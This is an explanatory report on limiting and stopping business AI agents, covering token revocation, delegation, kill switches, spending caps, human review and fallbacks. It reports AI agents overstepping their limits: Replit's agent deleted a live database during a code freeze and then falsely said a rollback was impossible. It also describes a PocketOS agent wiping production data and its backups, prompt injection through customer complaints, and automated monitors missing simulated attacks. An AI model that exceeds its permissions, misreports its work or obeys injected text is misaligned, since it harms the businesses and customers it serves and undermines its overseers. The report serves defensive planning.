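Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. A conventional refund program calls the same few functions every time, so its owner can list them in advance. An agent works out its steps as it goes. The kettle complaint may require the courier's tracking system, and next week's complaint may require a manufacturer's recall list. In the draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks industry how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions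 "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

A shop that gives its AI agent every permission any customer complaint has ever required gives it far more than it needs for most complaints. But if the agent has only the common permissions, it has to stop at every unusual case. One compromise is to start with few permissions and add others for a single task, removing them when the task ends. A person or another system has to approve each addition, and a supervisor who gets forty such requests a day will probably stop reading them.

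An agent also needs its own identity. If it logs in as the supervisor, the shop can't tell from the log which of them paid a refund, and cancelling the login locks the supervisor out too. If all 200 instances share one identity, the shop can't cut off one without cutting off the rest. Giving each instance its own identity within a named group lets the shop remove one misbehaving copy, or the whole group when the fault is in their shared model. Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of Teleport, which sells identity software, writes in TechInformed that most organisations can track human users and system logins but not which agent initiated an action or what privileges it had at the time. Kontsevoy has a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits the questions NIST was still asking in 2026.

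Giving an agent its own identity creates a security risk when it serves many people. Suppose the shop builds an assistant that can read payroll files because the finance director uses it. If a warehouse worker asks it what the manager earns, and the file server checks only the assistant's rights, the worker gets information they could not have opened directly. To prevent this, the server has to check both identities and allow only what the assistant and the person asking are each permitted to do. Similarly, nobody can delegate a right they don't have, so a supervisor with a $500 limit cannot create an agent with a $1,000 limit.

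### How long a cancelled permission keeps working

Suppose the supervisor notices wrong refunds and cancels the agent's access. The effect depends on how the gateway checks tokens.

The simplest method is a local check, in which the gateway verifies the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the identity service. This is fast and works even when the identity service is down, but cancelling a token doesn't change the token itself, so the gateway keeps accepting it until it expires. A 60-minute token issued at 12:00 and cancelled at 12:10 still works for another 50 minutes. At the earlier estimate of $30 a minute in wrong refunds, each instance loses $1,500 in that time. If all 200 instances hold tokens issued at noon, the loss is $300,000, and the supervisor's screen may show the access as cancelled throughout those 50 minutes.

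With a 5-minute token, the identity service refuses the next renewal and access ends within five minutes. This reduces the worst case to $30,000, but the instances have to contact the identity service far more often and soon stop working if it fails.

The gateway can instead check the token with the identity service on every call, so that a cancellation takes effect at the next request. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, a customer waiting for a refund won't notice, but a coding agent that makes 2,000 calls during a task would spend an extra 100 seconds waiting. When the identity service is down, the gateway must either refuse every request or let requests through unchecked. An attacker who can take down the identity service can therefore stop the shop's refunds if the gateway refuses requests, or keep a cancelled agent running if it lets them through.

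| How the gateway checks | Longest use after cancellation at minute 10 | Requests to the identity service, 200 instances | Ten-minute failure of the identity service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked locally | 50 minutes | About 3 a minute | About 33 instances lose access |
| 5-minute token, checked locally | 5 minutes | 40 a minute | All lose access within 5 minutes |
| Live check on every call | Until the next call | 1,200 a minute | All lose access at once |

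The last column assumes that the instances renew their tokens at evenly spread times and that the gateway refuses whatever it cannot check.

A business can mix these methods, for example by checking tokens locally when an agent reads an order and live when it moves money. The identity service can also send every gateway a list of cancelled tokens to check locally. TechTarget recommends sending cancellation commands immediately instead of having each system check for them at intervals. It also recommends locking or limiting an agent that loses contact with its controls, because a network fault could keep the cancellation from arriving.

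Cancelling a token achieves little if the agent can request a new one. The shop also has to disable the agent's identity and any other keys it has picked up. The earlier estimate of containment time included five minutes for carrying out a decision to stop. If tokens last an hour and are checked locally, that step alone could take 50 minutes.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

Sub-agents make cancellation harder. Suppose the refund agent hands the payment step to a sub-agent at 12:09, and the sub-agent gets its own 60-minute token. The supervisor cancels the refund agent at 12:10, but the sub-agent's token still works until 13:09. If the sub-agent can delegate too, it could start another agent at 13:08 with a token valid until 14:08. Further delegations could continue the chain all afternoon, even though nobody has approved anything since noon.

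A rule that no token may outlive the one it came from would end the whole chain at 13:00. To end it sooner, the identity service has to record who delegated to whom and cancel every token further down the chain. Suppose an order-lookup agent works for both the refund agent and a stock agent. *VERA*, a system covered in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cancels individual links between agents, and a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation to it remains valid. If the refund agent's link were cancelled, the lookup agent could therefore go on serving the stock agent. That is sensible if the fault lies in the refund agent, but if someone has hijacked the lookup agent, the shop has to disable it directly.

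Cryptography can stop permissions from growing as agents pass them on. Some tokens let a holder add restrictions but not remove them, so an agent with a $50 spending limit cannot give a sub-agent a higher one. Within that limit, according to the survey, a model may decide how much authority to pass on. A manipulated agent could give its full $50 authority to a helper that only needs to read an order.

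The bound also limits each token but not the number of tokens. A hundred sub-agents that can each refund $50 can refund $5,000 between them, ten times what the supervisor may approve. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol to address this. Before each transaction, the protocol checks the agent's current authority against the same organisational record that governs human staff, reserves the amount from any shared limit, and then issues a single-use credential. The reservation prevents two agents from both spending the same last $50, and a stolen copy of a used credential can't be used again. As with other live checks, the drawback is that every payment depends on a central record being reachable.

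### What exists and what is still a proposal

Much of the technology a company needs to control its own agents already exists. Booth and colleagues list standards that NIST might build on. OAuth handles permissions, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, already uses it. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM can create, update and remove identities across several systems. Companies have also started work on payments by agents. *Provable Authority* describes a Google protocol that ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction, and a Visa protocol that identifies agents to merchants.

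Companies lack an agreed way to fit these pieces together. *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers the whole life of a delegation. The European Union's AI Act also doesn't settle who is responsible when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. NIST published its draft in February 2026 and took comments until April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and that the demonstration project was still only planned in November. The draft limits the project to agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

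In an emergency, identity would help most with agents from outside the organisation, because an organisation under attack needs to know whom to call. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes three tools for this. Identity binding would link an agent or its actions to a person or company, without necessarily making the link public. Certification would give some assurance about how an agent behaves, and an agent ID would hold information about a particular instance of an agent.

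The intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face illustrates the need for agent IDs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected, because nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. An agent ID could have shortened the search if the agents had carried one. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but a privately hosted agent has no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel it to carry an identity. Identity schemes will therefore work best with operators who were already willing to respond when contacted.

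### Three failures of permission

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also reported that a rollback was impossible, although Lemkin then managed one. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. The agent could delete the data because it had write access to the live database, which an agent seldom needs when building an application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so that agents would experiment on a copy.

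A similar failure at the software company PocketOS left less to recover. An agent erased the company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds, Kontsevoy writes. That was too fast for anyone to have pressed a button in time, but if the agent's credentials had not reached the backups, the company would have lost some hours of work instead.

Human attackers stole much more money in October 2026, when the cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost about $6.34 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the attackers posed as recruiters in September and persuaded an engineer to download a coding assignment that contained malicious code. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets. One device held a token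 with permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. On 29 October the attackers moved the money through an internal service that signs transactions, bypassing the normal withdrawal process. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. The attackers apparently didn't need the keys, because the internal service would sign the withdrawals they submitted.

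Two permissions look responsible: the AI tools' access to other engineers' devices, and the token's right to deploy software close to the signing service. According to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, said that overly broad access granted while internal AI tools were being introduced may have been connected to the theft. The exact technical cause had still not been established at the end of November, so it is too early to say how much the AI tools contributed. An attacker who had reached the engineer's device by another route would have found the same token.

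The attackers reached that device nine days before the theft. A token that lasted an hour would have expired well before then, but an intruder who controls a device can often obtain new tokens from it. The attackers may also have used this token immediately to install something more durable. During the theft, five wallets transferred 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. Others later froze about $2.85 billion, less than half of the stolen assets.

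In all three cases, someone had granted a permission well before the harm, and narrowing it would have taken little effort. That is easy to see in hindsight, but a large company has thousands of such permissions, and the dangerous one rarely stands out beforehand.

### Treating the model as an insider

Nineteen days before the Binance theft, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat AI models as they treat powerful employees. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, even if it isn't malicious, and that companies have decades of practice in limiting the damage by establishing identities, restricting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries. Nadella calls for separating "the supply of intelligence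 from the authority over it", which means that customers should not rely on assurances from the model's builder.

Nadella argues that the controls on what a model may access and do must sit outside it, because nobody can yet attribute a model's output to specific training data or weights. With traditional software, engineers can usually trace what happened to a particular piece of code. Using a second model to watch the first helps, but Nadella warns that this can end in "nested black boxes". The idea of outside controls goes back to security research of the 1970s. Nadella's seven rules include an emergency brake and the advice to "trust the model the least" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

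Microsoft's advice is sound, as the three failures above show, though it also suits a company that sells identity and security software. But agents differ from employees in three ways. The shop's instances share their flaws, whereas one clerk's carelessness doesn't spread to the others. Much of the protection against human insiders depends on deterrents such as prison, which agents don't face. Agents also work too quickly for the monthly audits that are useful with employees. A company that copies its insider-risk programme for agents will therefore need tighter limits and faster checks than it uses for staff.

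Kontsevoy goes further and calls the kill switch a mistaken premise, because if an agent can act only within policy, "there is nothing to kill". This seems right for failures like PocketOS's, where the damage took seconds. But it depends on the business anticipating every harmful action in its policy, and a business that could do that would have little need for the agent's judgement.

### Commercial kill switches for agents

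Several companies now sell kill switches for agents, but these products do quite different things. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes one that detects when triggers repeatedly start an agent on the same records, and can disable those triggers before they run up a large bill. MuleSoft and CrowdStrike make broader claims for theirs.

The MuleSoft switch mentioned earlier works at a model proxy, a gateway between agents and the models they use. According to MuleSoft's announcement, quarantining an agent blocks every path it could take, and a single command restores it to its exact previous state. MuleSoft argues that if a false alarm causes only seconds of downtime, it makes sense to act on suspicion alone. That is a fair answer to Vermeer's worry that people would not use a kill switch, though a person may still need to finish a refund that stopped halfway.

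MuleSoft's documentation describes a more limited tool. According to *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, quarantine blocks an agent only at proxies where the customer has applied the kill-switch policy, and it works only on gateways that customers manage themselves. The customer must register each agent and make sure its tokens identify both the agent and the person it acts for. The system flags suspicious behaviour and keeps the flag in a queue, but by default it waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and problem. No agent is quarantined until a person has reviewed it, so the switch only speeds up carrying out a stop once someone has decided on it.

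A block at the model proxy does not stop refunds the model has already requested, so the shop also has to block the route to the payment company.

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) controls agents on the devices where they run. It says its AI Kill Switch uses sensor software already installed there to end a malicious agent in real time and prevent it from running again anywhere in the organisation. It also sells an identity service that gives agents short-lived, narrow credentials. This design could stop an agent's program as well as its access to a model, though presumably only on machines with the sensor. CrowdStrike was more cautious in its November announcement, describing "quick control over AI model access" and a foundation for coordinated containment of agents, which suggests that some of the coordination is not yet available.

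These are vendors' claims, and neither MuleSoft's documentation nor CrowdStrike's product page gives measured stopping times or cites outside tests. Customers can test much of this themselves. TechTarget advises regular shutdown drills that measure the response time, verify that credentials have stopped working and check that the agent cannot get around the shutdown signal. For the shop, a useful drill would start a sub-agent, cancel its parent, and then check whether the sub-agent can still pay a one-dollar refund.

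### Permissions that are harmful together

Suppose the refund agent is allowed to look up customers' orders and send emails. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent email a stranger the addresses of everyone who bought an expensive watch. An attacker could cause this with a prompt injection in a complaint. A gateway that checks one request at a time would allow it, because the lookup and the email are each permitted.

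Reviewing every combination of permissions in advance soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three. The order can matter too, since sending an email before reading an address is harmless, while the reverse may not be. Combinations of data are also hard to review. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of information an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. A delivery schedule and a staff rota may both be open to everyone in the shop, yet together they could show when the warehouse is full and unguarded.

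The gateway can base its decisions on what an agent has already done. *Bounded Agents*, a system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, records each session's history, scope and budgets, and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Someone still has to decide which combinations to prohibit. A more general rule would stop an agent from sending anything outside the company once it has read text from a stranger. Such a rule would require tracking where an agent's inputs came from, which NIST's planned project includes. But the refund agent reads a stranger's text in every task, so applying the rule strictly would prevent it from doing its job.

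The shop could instead split the work between two agents. The first reads the complaint and can only fill in a form with an order number, a reason from a fixed list and an amount. The second never sees the complaint and can only act on the form. An instruction hidden in the complaint may still produce a wrong amount, but the form has no field for requesting a list of addresses. This setup is less flexible, because a complaint that doesn't fit the form has to go to a person.

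Even a good session history misses harm that is spread across sessions. If each of 200 instances sends out one address by email, no single session looks unusual. The shop can keep one history for all its agents, but every action then depends on another central record. It has no such record for a supplier's agent, which may combine a harmless fact from the shop's agent with others that the shop never knew the supplier had.

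## Limits and fallbacks in business processes

A gateway that limits each refund to $50 will still allow ten thousand refunds of $45. Permissions apply to one request at a time, so a shop also needs limits on the total refunded in a given period and on how soon each refund becomes final. Businesses used most of these limits long before they used AI. Securities firms, for example, have let software trade for decades, and regulators have documented some of their failures almost minute by minute.

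### From a proposal to a payment

A refund has four stages. The model proposes it, the gateway checks it, the request goes to the payment company (execution), and the money reaches the customer's bank (settlement). After settlement, the shop can't recall the money without someone else's help. A card refund can take days to settle, and until then a mistake is fairly easy to correct.

| Stage | Suitable limits | Example at the shop | What still gets through |
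|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Volume cap | Each instance may request 20 refunds an hour | Twenty wrong refunds an hour |
| Check | Value cap, second approval | A supervisor must approve anything over $50 | Many wrong refunds of $45 |
| Execution | Delay, circuit breaker | Payments wait two hours, and all of them pause if the hourly total passes $10,000 | Errors that nobody notices in time |
| Settlement | Reversal | The shop asks the customer's bank for the money back | Money the customer has already withdrawn |

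Delaying refunds usually does little harm. In the earlier example, the shop lost $240,000 because it took 40 minutes to contain a fault. If the program had held every refund for two hours, all that money would still have been in the queue when someone noticed, and the shop could have deleted the wrong refunds. A delay only helps if someone checks the queue during those two hours and the agent can't release its own payments. It also doesn't suit urgent tasks, such as answering a customer who asks whether a smoking kettle is dangerous.

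In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents recover from their own errors, human reviewers answer six questions about each case. They check, among other things, whether the wrong values have been corrected, whether the agent told the user about the error before fixing it, whether the user agreed to the fix, and whether the agent changed anything else without consent. An agent that silently took $50 back from a customer's card would correct the shop's accounts but still fail on disclosure and consent.

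A circuit breaker automatically pauses a process when a measured quantity passes a threshold. An hourly cap lets refunds resume when the next hour begins, whereas a breaker can keep them paused until a person restarts them. If a fault lasts a 48-hour weekend, a cap of $10,000 an hour allows a loss of $480,000. A breaker with the same threshold limits the loss to $10,000, but a false alarm on Friday night could stop refunds all weekend.

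The breaker also has to measure the right thing. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) retells a story that circulates among developers about four research agents that ran for eleven days. Two of them were passing messages back and forth in a loop, thousands of times a day. Every health check was green because nothing had crashed, and nobody noticed the loop until someone opened an invoice for $47,000. At the average rate of spending, a breaker set at $500 a day would have tripped within three hours.

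### One budget for fifty instances

Suppose the shop limits each instance to $10,000 of refunds an hour and runs 50 instances. Together they can pay out $500,000 an hour. If the shop's software adds instances when the queue grows, a scam that lengthens the queue also raises the combined limit. With 200 instances, it would be $2 million an hour. A single hourly cap of $10,000 shared by all instances would not rise as the software adds more.

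A shared cap is harder to build because every instance has to check the same running total, often at the same moment. Suppose the total is $9,960, which is $40 below the cap, and each of the 50 instances tries to pay a $40 refund. If they all read the total before any of them updates it, each refund appears to fit under the cap, and the shop pays out $2,000. The kind of reservation that *Provable Authority* proposes prevents this only if the counter reads the total, compares it with the cap and adds the new refund in one indivisible step.

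Crashes complicate the count, because an instance may reserve $40 and then fail before it receives the payment company's reply. If the counter releases the $40, the shop may overspend. If it keeps the reservation, 250 such crashes would use up the hour's budget even if no customer had received anything. Giving each refund a unique number lets the shop compare its counter with the payment company's records, and lets the payment company recognise a repeated request and avoid paying it twice.

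If the counter is down, the shop must choose whether to stop its agents or let them run, as it must when its identity service fails. Hemingway recommends that controls "fail closed", so that agents stop, but the simplest example program in the same post keeps the agent running if the switch's setting is missing. This mistake is easy to make because it has no effect until the control fails. Failing closed on refunds annoys customers for a few hours, but stopping an agent that schedules ambulances could be worse than letting it overspend.

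One compromise is to hand out the refund budget in small advances. Each instance draws $100 from the shared total and draws more once that is spent. If the counter fails, the 50 instances can spend only what they already hold, at most $5,000 in total, and then they pass complaints to a person. Total refunds stay within $10,000, though an idle instance may hold $100 that a busy one needs.

A shared cap also lets an attacker block refunds to honest customers. If the cap is $10,000 an hour, someone who claims that much in false refunds at the start of each hour uses it up for everyone else. Adding smaller caps for each customer and each product makes this harder.

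### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

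In late July Knight had begun installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched the old function on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the step that signaled to the function when an order was complete, and it had never retested the function.

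When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending small orders without registering that it had filled the original ones. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own.

Knight's staff had received 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, the earliest at about 8:01 a.m. Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Engineers then looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Reverting to an earlier version is usually one of the safer ways to correct software, but here it activated the old function on those servers too.

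The account where Knight's unwanted shares piled up had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any system that could block an order. At that morning's average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The main monitoring screen didn't display the limits or generate automatic alerts, and it lagged when volume was high. To spot a breach, someone had to remember the limit and compare it with figures that were already out of date.

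Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), which was in force at the time, required more than this. Under the rule, brokers must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks and can't leave them to the customer who is trading.

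Knight had no firm-wide threshold that could block orders, no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Its compliance staff had still concluded that the firm met the rule, after listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked. They hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule. A shop could make the same mistake by listing its agent's limits without checking which of them can stop a payment.

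### Kill functions in European trading rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. A firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, sent each order. Guidance from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, in *Kill functionality* (2017) says that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders or any subset of them, though this doesn't have to be done with a single button.

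The function can cancel only unexecuted orders. At Knight, it could have cancelled orders still waiting at the exchanges, but not the millions that had already become trades. The regulation therefore also requires firms to set limits before releasing an algorithm. These cap the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. Other checks block orders of unusual price or size.

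The regulation also requires trading systems to count repeated executions and switch themselves off after a preset number, until a designated employee turns them back on. This would probably have stopped Knight's router early, because its fault was that it kept repeating orders. Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of an event, and firms must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

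Trading venues have their own kill function under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). A venue can cancel a member's orders when the member's systems have failed and it requests the cancellation, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. A firm with a broken router can therefore call the venue to stop its orders. The shop could make a similar arrangement with its payment company, agreeing in advance who may phone to freeze all outgoing refunds.

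Supervisors can apply such rules differently. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing on areas where national supervision of automated trading had diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing. The briefing also touches on the growing use of AI in trading.

### Market-wide halts

US exchanges also have circuit breakers for the whole stock market. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent causes another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3:25 p.m.

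In March 2020, as Covid spread, the US stock market's 7 per cent circuit breaker halted trading on four days within a fortnight. On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges ran the group, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so the people who operated and used the breakers were judging their own system. On three of the four days, the S&P 500 closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

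Critics worry that a trading halt can speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. Investors who see prices nearing the threshold may sell at once, because they might soon be unable to. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modelled it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) and found that volatility rises sharply near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They report that market data support the model.

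Research from WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found the opposite in the March 2020 halts. Traders tended to hold back just before the halts, and returns stabilised afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed effects that month. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading reopened, but investors also bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to steady the market and contributed to volatility. This may be partly because individual investors dominate trading in China.

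The US halts of 2020 probably did little damage. Showing that they helped is harder, because there were only four and central banks were intervening at the same time. The Chinese evidence suggests that the same kind of rule can work badly with different thresholds or participants.

The comparison with AI agents is useful but limited. A market halt gives investors time to absorb news and buyers time to appear, while pausing refunds only stops money from leaving. The magnet effect has a rough equivalent, because fraudsters who learn that the shop pauses refunds at $10,000 will hurry to claim theirs first. It makes sense for the shop to keep the threshold secret, which an exchange can't do.

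Trading is also easier to measure than the work of the shop's agent, because the whole market can watch one index and every loss is an amount of money. If the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, it may do serious harm without changing any number that the shop tracks. Knight could at least sell its unwanted shares, but the disclosure of an address can't be undone. US share trading also runs through a few exchanges that follow the same halt rules, while the shop's agent acts through companies that have never agreed on what should make them all stop.

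### How often people catch errors

Many businesses rely on a person to approve whatever the automatic limits don't block. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the other $189 billion to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion, according to the British regulator, the FCA. The trader had seen a warning that contained 711 alerts but showed only 18 at a time, according to the Bank of England. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override, but the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could click past without reading them all.

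A second approver doesn't always help, especially if each approver assumes that the other has looked carefully. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to Fortune (2025), the employee handling the payment and the official assigned to check it both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the entry, and Citi reversed the credit several hours later. The Independent reported that, according to Citi, a payment of that size could never have gone out. If so, limits at execution protected the bank after approval had failed.

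Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the company swapped a clearly dangerous command into one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

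Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were using a practice environment, and people guarding their own files might be more careful. Still, 13.6 per cent is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous. Keeping the human check as well would have added almost nothing in this experiment, because people caught only six commands that the automated check missed. Together, the two would have blocked 89.6 per cent.

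Automated checks also miss attacks. Apollo Research, a safety company, built attacks to get past Anthropic's check, which still missed 7 per cent of them after improvements. Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, did much worse on another set of 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that it missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. A shop that replaces its reviewers with a second model should therefore keep its fixed caps.

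People who review AI-written code in real software projects also seem to become less strict with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards all code.

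The agents may also have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their code. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly and don't claim to have proved the cause. They think habit is the more likely explanation, because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

Human review is less reliable when reviewers get too many requests or too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues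 that the reviewer will reflexively approve a malicious action in the longer list. That work uses modelling and didn't test human reviewers, but it is consistent with the decline Anthropic measured.

A reviewer who did as poorly as the coding testers would catch 13.6 per cent of wrong refunds, reducing the shop's $240,000 loss to about $207,000. A $20 cap on wrong refunds would reduce it to at most $96,000. Approval is more useful for a few large decisions. Anthropic's users approved 97 per cent of individual requests but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, perhaps because plans are easier to judge and come up less often.

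The shop could send its supervisor twenty refunds a day instead of two thousand, and show the amount and the customer's history in plain words. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing anyone with a long unbroken run of approvals. The shop could also occasionally add a refund it knows is wrong to the queue, and after a few months it would know how many of these its supervisors catch.

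### Working without the AI

A business that can't work without its AI will hesitate to pause it, and sometimes someone else makes that decision. Customers who relied on Anthropic's restricted models in June 2026 had to do without them for up to 18 days. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes several bills in the US Congress that have given businesses further reason to plan for a shutdown.

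Planning begins with identifying what depends on the agent. The consultancy Capgemini suggests asking which services rely on it, what an outage would cost, who has the authority to stop it and whether it needs an immediate backup. The answers can reveal unexpected dependencies. For example, the refund agent may also be the only thing that updates the stock records, so the warehouse would start ordering the wrong goods a day after the agent is stopped.

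Connecting a process directly to one supplier's interface makes that supplier slow to replace. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* recommends that companies put their own software in between, so that they can redirect requests to a different model or to an open one on their own servers. Gartner sells such advice, but the point is sound. Redirecting requests takes minutes, but checking whether the new model makes acceptable decisions takes much longer, so the shop has to test its backup on past complaints beforehand.

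Each fallback covers different failures. An older model from the same supplier needs little adjustment and would have helped many customers in June, but it does not help if the supplier's whole service goes down or the supplier closes the account. A second supplier covers those cases but requires another contract and regular testing. An open model on the shop's own hardware keeps working whatever happens to suppliers, though it may be weaker, and the shop has to maintain the machines.

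Staff can do the work manually without a model, but they rarely have the capacity to do all of it. NEPIC, a British industry group, gives the example of an accountancy practice that uses an agent to take on new clients. Suppose the agent processes 60 clients a day and one employee can process six. With three trained employees and no agent, the practice would fall 42 clients further behind each day. An outage as long as June's, which included twelve working days, would leave a backlog of 504 clients. The practice would have to decide in advance which clients to process first.

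Those three employees also need to remember how to do the work. Fuqua points out in *AI Dependencies and Business Continuity* that continuity plans used to assume people could step back in when technology failed, and that AI may have eroded the skills this requires. One remedy is to leave a small share of ordinary cases to staff every week. This costs money even when nothing goes wrong, which is probably why many firms won't do it.

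The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. It requires them to have tested exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions, and the plans must identify alternatives and explain how to move the work. Regulation 2017/589 also requires trading firms to plan for the loss of external suppliers and to test those plans every year. A bank that leaves an AI supplier can take its data and instructions but not the model's weights, so the replacement model will produce different decisions in some cases.

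A fallback can also fail at the same time as the system it replaces. In June 2024 ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity all had outages at roughly the same time, according to an article on longform.social. Services may share a cloud provider, or users of a failed service may overload the next one. If two suppliers are each down 1 per cent of the time and their outages are independent, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a fifth of the outages hit both suppliers, that rises to about 18 hours.

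Misbehaviour spreads to a fallback more easily than an outage does. If the fault lies in the shop's instructions or in overly broad permissions, a backup model will have the same fault. Software that switches to a backup whenever the main agent stops is therefore dangerous when combined with a circuit breaker, because it may restart the harm the breaker just stopped. It should switch only when service is lost, and a person should decide what happens after a breaker trips.

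Drills are needed to find out whether these limits and fallbacks work, but they carry some risk. In October 2011, less than a year before its collapse, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with test data. One trading desk's system was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then added a check of the test data to its checklist but didn't consider more broadly how to stop erroneous orders.

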